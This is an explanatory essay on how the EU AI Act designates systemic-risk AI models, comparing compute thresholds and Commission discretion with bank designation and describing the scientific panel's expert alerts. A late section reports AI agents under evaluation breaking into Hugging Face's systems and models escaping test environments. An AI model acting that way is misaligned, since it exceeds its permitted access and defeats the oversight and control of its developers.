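# Supervisory discretion and expert alerts in designating systemic-risk AI models

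## What designation means and where judgment enters

Designation is an official decision that places extra obligations on a named firm or AI model. Financial regulators began designating banks and other firms after the 2008 crisis, choosing those so large or so entangled with the rest of the system that their collapse would hurt people who had never done business with them. The European Union now has a comparable power over AI. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places extra safety duties on providers of certain general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can competently do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

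Most rules for advanced AI use a numeric threshold, usually an amount of computation, to decide which models face extra obligations. The AI Act sets such a threshold, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, may also designate a model that falls below it if the Commission judges that the model belongs with those above. Supervisory discretion is this freedom to decide a case by judgment instead of by formula. Financial regulators have more than a decade of experience with it, some of it bad, while AI regulators have almost none.

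### Why some firms and models carry extra duties

One reason to single out big banks is that their managers weigh the bank's own gains and losses but have little reason to consider the losses its collapse would spread to other banks, borrowers and taxpayers. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2019), the international standard, describes a second problem. If everyone expects a government to rescue the bank, creditors stop watching it closely and it takes more risk, which makes a rescue more likely. A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, must therefore hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, which lists the current requirements, puts this extra capital at 1% to 3.5% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk.

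The point about outsiders carries over to AI fairly directly, though the point about rescues has no obvious counterpart. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and difficulty controlling a model that acts autonomously. In both cases, most of the people at risk are not the provider's customers, so the provider has weaker commercial reasons to prevent the harm than the public has for wanting it prevented.

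### What changes for a provider

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market has some paperwork to do. The list in the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes technical documentation for regulators, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A provider whose model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" has four more duties, with the full wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

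- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm), and keep a record of the results.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible fixes, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.
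- It must keep the model and the hardware behind it secure against theft and attack.

Providers may follow an approved code of practice to show that they comply, or persuade the Commission that some other method is adequate.

Developers of open models also lose an exemption once their model counts as one with systemic risk. A free and open-source licence normally excuses a provider from the documentation duties and, if the provider is outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. Timing matters more here than it does for a bank, because a designation made after an open release comes late. The European Commission points out that some of the safety duties may be harder to carry out by then, since anyone can hold a copy of the model and strip out the safeguards.

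Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The €15 million figure therefore matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million; a company with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission must hear the provider first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Designation adds obligations that a provider can be fined for breaching, but it does not raise the maximum fine, which is the same for every provider of a general-purpose model.

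The Commission's powers to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines took effect only on 2 August 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

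### The two routes in Article 51

A model can enter the systemic-risk category in two ways, only one of which is designation in the strict sense. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs in the category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is legally presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. No official has to decide this, because the provider calculates the total itself, normally before a large training run begins. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

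The other route is an individual decision by the Commission. It may find that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models above the compute threshold, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do so on its own initiative (ex officio) or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned notice from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reasoning. Lawmakers treat training compute as one of several approximations of capability, expect the threshold to need adjustment as algorithms and hardware improve, and add individual decisions to complement it.

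On a strict reading, a model trained with far less than 10^25 operations could still qualify by having high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 mentions indicators and benchmarks as ways of assessing them. In practice, classification depends almost entirely on the compute threshold. The European Commission states in its published answers to companies' questions that it does not expect providers below the threshold to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model. So if a model below the threshold is dangerous, these rules do not require its provider to report it, and someone else has to identify the danger.

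The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, but it also allows the designation of a model with an equivalent *impact*. A mediocre model with an enormous number of users would seem to meet the designation test more easily than the definition. Recital 111 favours the broader reading, since it treats significant impact through reach as a separate ground, but recitals guide interpretation and do not override the articles.

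The Commission also exercises judgment over models that have crossed the threshold. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider may argue that such a model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument, and the provider's duties apply in the meantime. A provider can succeed with evidence that the model's capabilities are weak, but generally not with evidence of good safeguards. In the Commission's view, safeguards may reduce a systemic risk to an acceptable level, but the model still presents that risk.

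A provider whose model the Commission has designated by decision can instead ask for a reassessment. It must wait at least six months and give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but does not have to reopen the case.

### Two errors and two complaints

Any system of designation can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and a compute threshold will do both. A wasteful training run can push a mediocre model over 10^25 operations, while an efficient run can leave a very capable model below that number. The rules therefore let providers argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and let the Commission designate a dangerous model below it. Lowering the threshold misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Judgment is attractive because it could, at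 least in principle, reduce both errors at once.

When an authority designates a harmless model, the provider pays for unnecessary tests, reports and security. The provider knows it is paying and has lawyers to object. If the authority misses a dangerous model, the public bears the harm, possibly much later, and the company that knows the model best benefits from staying silent. An authority that only responds to complaints will therefore hear far more about models it shouldn't have designated than about those it missed.

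Critics of discretion make two main complaints. The first is that officials may treat similar models differently, so a provider cannot tell in advance whether its model will be designated. A numerical compute threshold lets the provider know before it spends anything on training. The second is that when officials are free to decide either way, others have reason to lobby them, including the provider, a government that wants its national champion spared, or a foreign government that regards designation as a trade barrier. A compute threshold is less open to this pressure because lobbying cannot change how many operations a training run used.

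Both complaints have force, but they apply to a formula more than they seem to. Somebody chose the 10^25 threshold, and Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend it when the state of the art requires it. Each amendment will be a judgment with identifiable winners and losers. A committee likewise set the cut-off score above which a bank becomes a G-SIB, fixing it at the end of 2012. A formula moves the discretion to an earlier, more general decision that officials make for everybody at once, which makes favouritism harder but doesn't ensure that the line is correct.

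### The financial bodies and the scale they form

Most of the evidence on how such discretion works in practice comes from four financial bodies.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the main international standards for banks. These standards take legal effect only when national authorities adopt them. To identify G-SIBs, the Committee computes a score from data that the banks report. Supervisors may depart from the score in a later step, the supervisory overlay, but the Committee reserves this for exceptional cases, which it expects to be rare.

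The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments set up in 2009, coordinates financial regulation across countries. It receives the Basel Committee's recommendations on G-SIBs and makes the final decisions together with national authorities.

Congress created the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in a 2010 reform law. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the heads of the federal financial regulators sit on it. It can vote to place an individual nonbank financial firm, such as an insurer, under the supervision of the Federal Reserve.

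The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. It issues warnings and recommendations but cannot compel anyone to follow them. Recipients of a recommendation must either follow it or give reasons for not doing so, a rule known as "act or explain".

These bodies can be ordered by how much the outcome depends on persuasion. Under the Basel method, the score determines nearly every outcome, and anyone who wants a different result has to meet a high standard. FSOC has no decisive score, so its members have to convince one another, but their vote binds the firm. The ESRB has to convince another authority that holds a power it lacks. The AI Act has a counterpart to each. Its compute threshold, which can be rebutted only in exceptional cases, resembles the Basel method, a Commission decision on a single model resembles an FSOC designation, and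 the scientific panel, like the ESRB, can issue alerts but can't decide.

Designating an AI model differs from designating a bank in the kind of harm being judged. Supervisors designate a bank for the damage its failure would do. The Basel Committee leaves out how likely that failure is, so a cautious, well-run bank can rank at the top of the list. The AI Act is similar in that good safeguards do not normally take a model out of the category. But the Act designates a model for what it can do or how far it reaches, and the harm need not involve any failure, since a model that helps someone design a pathogen may be working as it was trained to.

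That makes it harder for the AI authority to base its decisions on evidence. A bank's size, its claims on foreign borrowers and the payments it handles are all amounts it can report in euros. The Basel Committee considered statistical models that would estimate each bank's contribution to systemic risk directly, but found them too immature and stayed with the reported amounts. For AI models, the closest equivalents are training compute and user numbers, and neither measures capability. According to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after it has gone on the market.

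## Deciding when a case needs judgment as well as a threshold

Before an authority can designate a model by judgment, it has to decide whether to examine the model at all. For most models it should rely on the threshold alone, because individual review takes expert time and unsettles providers who had planned around the threshold. The authority therefore needs a way to tell which models warrant review.

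### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules, whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, from standards, whose content is worked out afterwards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. The AI Act's compute threshold is a rule, while the Commission's power to designate individual models is much closer to a standard.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between the two largely as a question of when to gather information. A rule takes more work to write, because the lawmaker must investigate before anyone acts. A standard takes more work to use, because companies have to guess how officials will apply it and officials have to investigate each case. Investigating once and writing a rule therefore saves work if the same situation will come up thousands of times, but waiting saves work if it will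 come up rarely, or never in the same form twice. Kaplow also argues that rules guide behaviour better, since people can find out what a rule requires before they act.

As large AI models become more common, the case for a numerical threshold grows stronger. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. No authority could hold a full inquiry into each of them. But a rule saves money only if it lasts long enough to repay the research behind it. When training methods change within months, the lawmaker has to either keep paying for new research or retain a number it no longer believes in. Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard for models that are unusually dangerous for their size, because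 they are probably few and unlike one another, and a lawmaker would struggle to describe them in advance.

### Why good decisions can add up to a bad policy

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives a reason to distrust case-by-case decisions even when officials are well informed and mean well. Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, and the government announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. Once houses exist, protecting them is the best option left. People expect this, so they build there anyway, and the government then builds levees. A law against building there would have produced a better result.

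Their two-period model locates the problem in a single term. Private parties make a choice x₁, the authority then sets a policy π₂, and private parties respond with x₂. S is the welfare of society, and X₁ and X₂ describe how the private choices depend on policy and on what came before. An authority that decides case by case considers only the effects still to come. The best plan would also take account of

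(∂X₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The first factor is how much the expected policy changes the earlier private choice, x₁. The second is how much that choice matters to society, both directly and through later private choices. The authority acts after x₁ has been chosen, so it has no reason to count the product of these two factors. Case-by-case decisions therefore match the best plan only if one of the factors is zero.

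Neither factor appears to be zero for AI models. A developer chooses how to train and release a model before the authority decides whether to designate it. After an open release, the duties prevent less and many businesses may already depend on the model, so not designating it may well be the best remaining option. A developer who foresees this has a reason to release early and openly, much as people had a reason to build on the flood plain.

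An authority could also make the opposite mistake by promising small developers light oversight below the threshold and then designating the first one to succeed. Other developers would then trust the promise less. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were similarly holding back investment because they expected price controls later.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy is simple rules, so that everyone notices a departure, combined with procedures that make the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggest, for example, a two-year delay before new rules take effect. That may suit tax rates, but in AI it would leave the authority with a threshold designed for much older models.

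Still, a commitment doesn't have to be a fixed number. Kydland and Prescott themselves analyse feedback rules, under which policy responds to the state of the economy in a way set beforehand. An authority could announce that it will examine any model showing certain signs and publish its reasons whenever it decides not to designate one. This commitment is weaker than the one they wanted, but an authority could keep it while the technology changes.

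### Weighing a single case

A simple decision rule compares the harm that designation would prevent with what designation would cost:

**Designate if p × H × s > C.**

p is the probability that the model causes serious harm, H is the size of that harm, and s is the share of it that the extra duties would prevent. C is the cost of the duties to the provider, the authority, and users who get a useful model later or not at all. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and C is €25 million throughout.

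| Case | Probability | Harm | Share prevented | Harm prevented, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | €10 billion | 20% | €40 million | Designate |
| Half the probability | 1% | €10 billion | 20% | €20 million | Leave alone |
| Duties come after an open release | 2% | €10 billion | 10% | €20 million | Leave alone |
| Rarer but much larger harm | 0.5% | €100 billion | 20% | €100 million | Designate |

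Halving the probability of catastrophe reverses the answer, and probably no evidence could reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance. An authority that presents €40 million as a finding therefore claims more than it knows.

The formula is more useful for finding the probability at which designation breaks even. With the other starting figures unchanged, designation pays whenever the probability exceeds €25 million ÷ (€10 billion × 20%), or 1.25%. Experts who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is well above or well below one in 80. If they can't, the true probability may be close to 1.25%, where a mistake is fairly cheap. Designating at 1% wastes €5 million on average, and failing to designate at 2% loses €15 million. The expensive mistakes happen when the true probability is far from the authority's estimate.

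That makes it worth paying to find out more. Suppose the authority thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. The average is 2%, so designating immediately brings an expected net gain of €15 million. If testing could reveal which figure was right, the authority would designate only at 3.5%, for a net gain of €45 million half the time, or €22.5 million on average. Testing is therefore worth up to €7.5 million, minus any harm that occurs while the authority waits for results.

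Two of the inputs are easy to get wrong for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. The share prevented, s, has to exclude whatever the provider would have done anyway, so it may be small for a careful company. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California lawmakers legislating on advanced models found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently. The other problem, which Kydland and Prescott identified, is that a calculation for one model leaves out how the decision will affect the next developer. In the table's third case, leaving the model alone is right for that model, but a policy of exempting every model already released openly would reward developers for releasing before anyone could object.

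The cost calculation also cannot replace the AI Act's test of equivalent capabilities or impact, because a model could pass the calculation and still fail that test. The calculation helps an authority choose which cases to pursue, though officials have incentives to choose differently, such as fear of blame.

### Signs that a model deserves a closer look

The authority can't run this calculation for every model, so it needs signs that are easy to notice. Perhaps the most direct is a model that is more capable than its training compute would suggest. If a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute performs as well as the leading models on hard tests of biology or hacking, the threshold has missed the kind of model it was meant to catch. But a high score may only mean that the test questions leaked into the training data, so the authority should repeat the test with new questions before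 drawing conclusions.

Unusual reach matters because it raises the size of the harm more than its probability. If a mediocre model were built into the software of thousands of hospitals, one flaw could cause thousands of failures on the same day. Training compute does not indicate how widely a model is used, and the number of users can grow long after training has finished.

A serious incident is stronger evidence than any test because something has actually gone wrong, but an authority may not hear about it. Among general-purpose models, the AI Act requires incident reports only for those already in the systemic-risk category. California's law encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below its threshold, but does not require them to. An authority may therefore learn of such an incident from a journalist or an outside researcher.

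A new training method can change how capable a model is at a given compute figure. The European Commission's text of Recital 111 counts the computation used for pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning before deployment. It does not mention the computation a model uses when answering, which can also improve results. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs to pass on some of its ability with little computation. If a method like this spreads, the threshold is wrong for a whole class of models, and amending it would be better than designating them one by one. Individual designation makes more sense for the first few cases, before anyone knows whether the method will spread.

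### Laws that rely on the threshold alone

Several US states regulate advanced models without giving their regulators a comparable power. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models" (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations). It puts heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois adopted the same two figures in a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports.

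Only the Legislature can change California's threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, according to Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are the strengths of a rule in Kaplow's sense. The department invited public comments for this work until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

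An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Lawmakers replaced that power with annual recommendations from the department, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Proposed amendments to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to an earlier Assembly analysis. Lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

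New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. From January 2028, it must also publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. The Act does not expressly let the office change the compute threshold or designate a model below it. If the office tried to do either through its general rulemaking power, it would probably be challenged in court, since the threshold is part of the statute.

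These laws are predictable, and they mostly require developers to publish and report information, so a mistake at the boundary burdens developers less than it would under a stricter law. But it is easy to think of cases the laws would get wrong. A new company could raise billions from investors and train one of the world's most capable models before it earned $500 million a year. It would have to report incidents and publish basic information about the model, but it would not have to write and follow a safety framework. A California official who noticed this could only recommend a change. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat the matter as urgent.

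### Would a better threshold be enough?

One could reply that these are faults of particular thresholds, and that lawmakers should write better ones. Kaplow's article gives this reply some support by separating when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. Crude rules catch the wrong cases because they lack detail, and lawmakers can write detailed rules in advance. A threshold could combine compute with test scores and user numbers, and Recital 111 already says that benchmarks should supplement the compute figure. A fixed limit on user numbers, for instance, could deal with many cases of unusual reach without requiring anyone's judgment.

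New York tried a more detailed rule. The RAISE Act as first signed also covered certain models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes that version's reference to "similar or equivalent capabilities". The provision was dropped from the final text. It would have closed a gap, but someone would still have had to decide whether two models' capabilities were equivalent, which is much the same judgment that the AI Act gives to the Commission.

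Test scores exist only after training, so a developer cannot know in advance whether the law will apply. A developer who knows the test can also train a model to score just below the limit. Compute is harder to manipulate in this way, although it is a worse measure of danger.

A better threshold would reduce the number of cases that need judgment, and an authority that keeps designating models for the same reason should turn that reason into a rule. But even a better threshold can't cover a training method that nobody had thought of when lawmakers wrote the threshold. Until they amend it, the Commission can designate a model trained that way if the model meets the legal test, whereas regulators in California and New York would have to wait for their legislatures to act.

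## Raising an expert alert under the AI Act

The AI Act's 60-member scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model below the compute threshold. The alert places no duties on the provider, but the AI Office must evaluate it and decide within two weeks whether to investigate.

### Two grounds for an alert

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (point (a)) or meets the conditions of Article 51, which defines the systemic-risk category (point (b)).

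To use the risk ground, the panel must identify a specific danger, such as a model that can take over a type of controller used in power grids across Europe. It can also use this ground for a model that is already in the systemic-risk category. To use the classification ground, the panel needs evidence of the model's capability or reach, but it does not have to name a particular harm. Under both grounds, the panel needs only a reason to suspect, not proof.

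The alert must name a point of contact at the provider and describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for raising it. The panel adds whatever else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. A two-page alert could meet these requirements.

### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), more than eight months after applications closed. Most members work in academia. They serve for two years, and the Commission can reappoint them. According to the Commission's page on the panel, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

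Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience and had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields listed in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), which range from measuring training compute to cyberattacks and biological risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs how the panel works, allows at most three members from any one EU country and reserves four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Eleven of the 60 members come from elsewhere, one fewer than the limit.

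Panel members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years that came from organisations with an interest in the panel's field. They must also declare their current investments. The Commission publishes the declarations.

A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone, though the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted a declared conflict to do so. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes a draft of the regulation that barred members from having "financial or other interests" in a provider. The final version dropped that sentence. The looser rule has some merit, because many of the people who understand these models best have worked with the companies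 that build them. But it leaves outsiders to read the declarations and judge whether a member is too close to a company.

### From suspicion to a vote

Members can decide at any time to prepare an alert on their own initiative, and the regulation sets no minimum number of members for starting one. After consulting the chair, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors to help.

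Only an appointed rapporteur can ask for a provider's confidential information. Unless the Commission makes one of them rapporteur, members who start an alert themselves have to rely on published research, their own tests and whatever people tell them. They also work unpaid, because the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. They can hold a hearing with outside experts or companies if at least three members ask for one and the chair and the Secretariat (the AI Office and the Commission's research centre) agree. The Secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing is a poor way to follow up a confidential tip.

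A rapporteur who wants the provider's data needs the backing of a third of the members, or 20 of the 60. The rapporteur must show that they cannot do the task without the data and that they are requesting no more than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, taking trade secrets into account, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission may send a formal request to the provider. Only the rapporteur and the contributors can see the provider's answer, and only for a limited time.

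The whole panel then votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, or 31 votes if every seat is filled, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure may allow a silence procedure, in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. That would be quicker, but an alert that passed mainly because members did not respond would carry less weight.

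Members sign a declaration of confidentiality and owe professional secrecy under the EU treaties. The Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks these rules. The finished alert goes to the AI Office through a secure interface, which also lets the panel correct or withdraw it later.

### What the AI Office must do

Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office must decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. These allow the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model, or ask the provider to take measures such as reducing the risk. If the AI Office uses none of these powers, it closes the alert. Before using any, it informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and three panel members advise on the measures.

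The deadline leaves room for delay. The AI Office can ask for additional information at any point before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel provides it. Designation is also a separate decision, and the regulation sets no deadline for it. The AI Office meets its obligation if it acts promptly on an alert by requesting documents, even if the Commission takes another year to decide on designation.

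ICCL complained that the draft set no deadlines for the panel's requests and did not require the AI Office to publish its decisions. The final regulation added deadlines but no duty to publish. It also does not require the AI Office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert, although the Office must give reasons for refusing a request for information.

### The puzzle in Article 52(4)

Article 52(4) of the Act lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert "pursuant to Article 90(1), point (a)", which is the risk ground. It omits alerts on the classification ground, even though they seem made for designation. Article 51 has no such restriction and refers only to "a qualified alert from the scientific panel".

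This could make sense if each ground for an alert has its own route to designation. Article 52(1) separately lets the Commission designate a model that presents systemic risks if nobody has notified the Commission of it. An alert on the classification ground could prompt such a designation, for instance when a provider has crossed the compute threshold without notifying the Commission. Mishcon de Reya's text of *Recital 113* gives this reading some support, because it discusses alerts immediately after models that the provider has failed to notify. The wording of Article 51 also supports it. A model below the threshold that qualifies only through equivalent capabilities or impact does not meet the conditions of Article 51 until the Commission decides that it does, so strictly speaking the panel cannot suspect that it already meets them.

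On the broader reading, either ground can lead to designation. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) describes both grounds and then treats designation as a possible result of an alert, without distinguishing between the grounds. The European Commission's text of *Recital 163* also supports this reading. It extends alerts to models that meet criteria which "would lead to a classification", and that wording fits a model the Commission has not yet classified.

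*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) makes a third argument, that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient, because the model must also present systemic risk as the Act defines it. If that is right, there is a reason for Article 52(4) to refer to the risk ground, since an alert about capabilities alone would establish only one of the two conditions. But under Article 51, high-impact capabilities are enough to classify a model.

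The reference may also be a mistake. Article 90 itself describes the provider to be contacted as the provider of a model "with systemic risk", even when the alert is meant to establish whether the model belongs in that category. *Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* (2024), a draft from February of that year, already contains both grounds, so lawmakers did not add the classification ground at the last minute. If the reference is a mistake, it had still not been corrected in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act and refers only to point (a).

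The broader reading seems to fit the purpose of alerts better, but the choice of reading has little practical effect. The Commission can always designate a model on its own initiative, using the facts in an alert on either ground. It could give that answer in court if a provider challenged the designation because the panel had chosen the wrong ground. The panel can avoid the dispute by citing both grounds whenever it has the evidence, and the Commission can state in its decision that it would have acted without the alert.

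### The panel's record so far

In its first months, the EU panel has dealt mostly with models that escaped control during testing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed that breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The UN panel is separate from the EU panel, although Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU one.

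The EU panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, whether developers can still monitor their models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it does not, the AI Office could be unable to take enforcement action even after an accurate alert about such a model.

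On 23 November, the panel met in person for the first time. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and invited members to suggest topics for future work. Members spent the afternoon scoping their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the chair and vice-chair had met the AI Board and the Act's Advisory Forum the week before.

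No qualified alert is publicly known as of early December 2026. The Commission's page on the panel and its account of the November meeting mention none. An alert could exist without having been published, because the Secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations but is not expressly required to publish alerts. However, the panel was defining its initial work in late November, so it has probably not issued one.

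The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show that the panel can influence enforcement without an alert. This worked because the AI Office was already looking into the incidents. An alert would be more useful for a model that the AI Office has not noticed.

### An alert for an invented model

Suppose a company called Quillmere sells access to Quillmere-2, a model it trained with a fifth of the threshold compute. Panel members notice that the model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Quillmere has announced that it will release the model openly in six weeks. An alert might contain the following.

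| Part of the alert | What the panel writes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Quillmere's head of legal affairs, with an email address and phone number | The company's website or official register |
| Model | Quillmere-2, the version on sale since March, which writes text and code and answers questions in many fields | Product documentation and a range of ordinary tasks, to show that the model is general-purpose |
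| Grounds | Both the risk ground and the classification ground | The findings below |
| Compute | About 2 × 10^24 operations | The company's own figure, marked as unverified, and an independent estimate |
| Capability | It broke into 23 of 40 practice networks; two leading models managed 25 and 21 | Full test logs, the same tools and time for each model, and a repeat by another laboratory on new networks |
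| Risk at Union level | In 6 of 10 trials it took over a simulated grid controller of a type used in 14 member states | A specialist's review of the simulation, and sales data showing where utilities use the device |
| Doubts | Real networks have staff watching them, and the practice networks did not | An explanation of which results would change the panel's view |
| Urgency | The open release is six weeks away | The company's announcement |
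| Action sought | Obtain Quillmere's own security tests, evaluate the model before release and consider designation | A list of the documents and tests that would settle the doubts |

Article 90 does not expressly require the last three rows, but they may be the most useful to an official with two weeks to decide. The row on the model is easy to neglect. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses ESM3, a biology model that might qualify for designation. Because the Commission's guidelines include a language requirement, it would first have to interpret "generality" broadly enough to cover a model specialised in proteins. An alert about such a model would have to address that point before its evidence of danger could count.

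The panel also needs to word the test results carefully, because with only 40 networks, the difference between 21 and 25 successes could easily be chance. The panel can say that Quillmere-2 performed about as well as the leading models on this test, but not that it ranks between them, and certainly not that it matches them at everything.

### How alerts go wrong

An alert that Quillmere-2 "could assist cyberattacks" would be true but nearly useless, because most capable models could do so. The law does little to force the panel to be more precise. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. A vague alert passes that uncertainty on to the AI Office, which has limited capacity to resolve it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the office's evaluation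 unit at 36. Officials with several other open cases can act on an alert that specifies which test to run, but they will be tempted to return a general warning and ask for more detail.

The opposite mistake is to wait until the evidence is complete. If the panel first asks for Quillmere's internal test results, the AI Office may take two weeks to decide on the request, and the company might need three more to answer. Redrafting and voting would add another week, and the AI Office would need two more to process the alert, making eight weeks in total. By then anyone could have had a copy of the model for two weeks. An alert based on the panel's own tests could get a decision almost four weeks before the release, though that is still little time for an investigation. The panel can correct or withdraw an alert later, so it has less reason to wait until it is certain.

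Confidential data causes a further problem even when the panel obtains it in time. At most three members can see the provider's documents, but 31 must vote for the alert, so at least 28 have to either trust their colleagues or vote on the public evidence. The panel therefore has good reason to base alerts on tests that any member can check, and to ask the AI Office to obtain the remaining evidence. Provider data may also be wrong. Uuk describes an open letter warning that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter urges the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

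The hardest failure to detect is an alert that nobody sends. A member who has spent unpaid weeks on a draft must persuade 30 colleagues to risk their reputations on it, knowing that the AI Office can close it without giving reasons. Mentioning the concern to an official at the next meeting is easier and sometimes enough, but an informal remark starts no deadline and may leave no record. A panel that worries about being ignored may also save its alerts for near-certain cases, although the Act requires only a reason to suspect.

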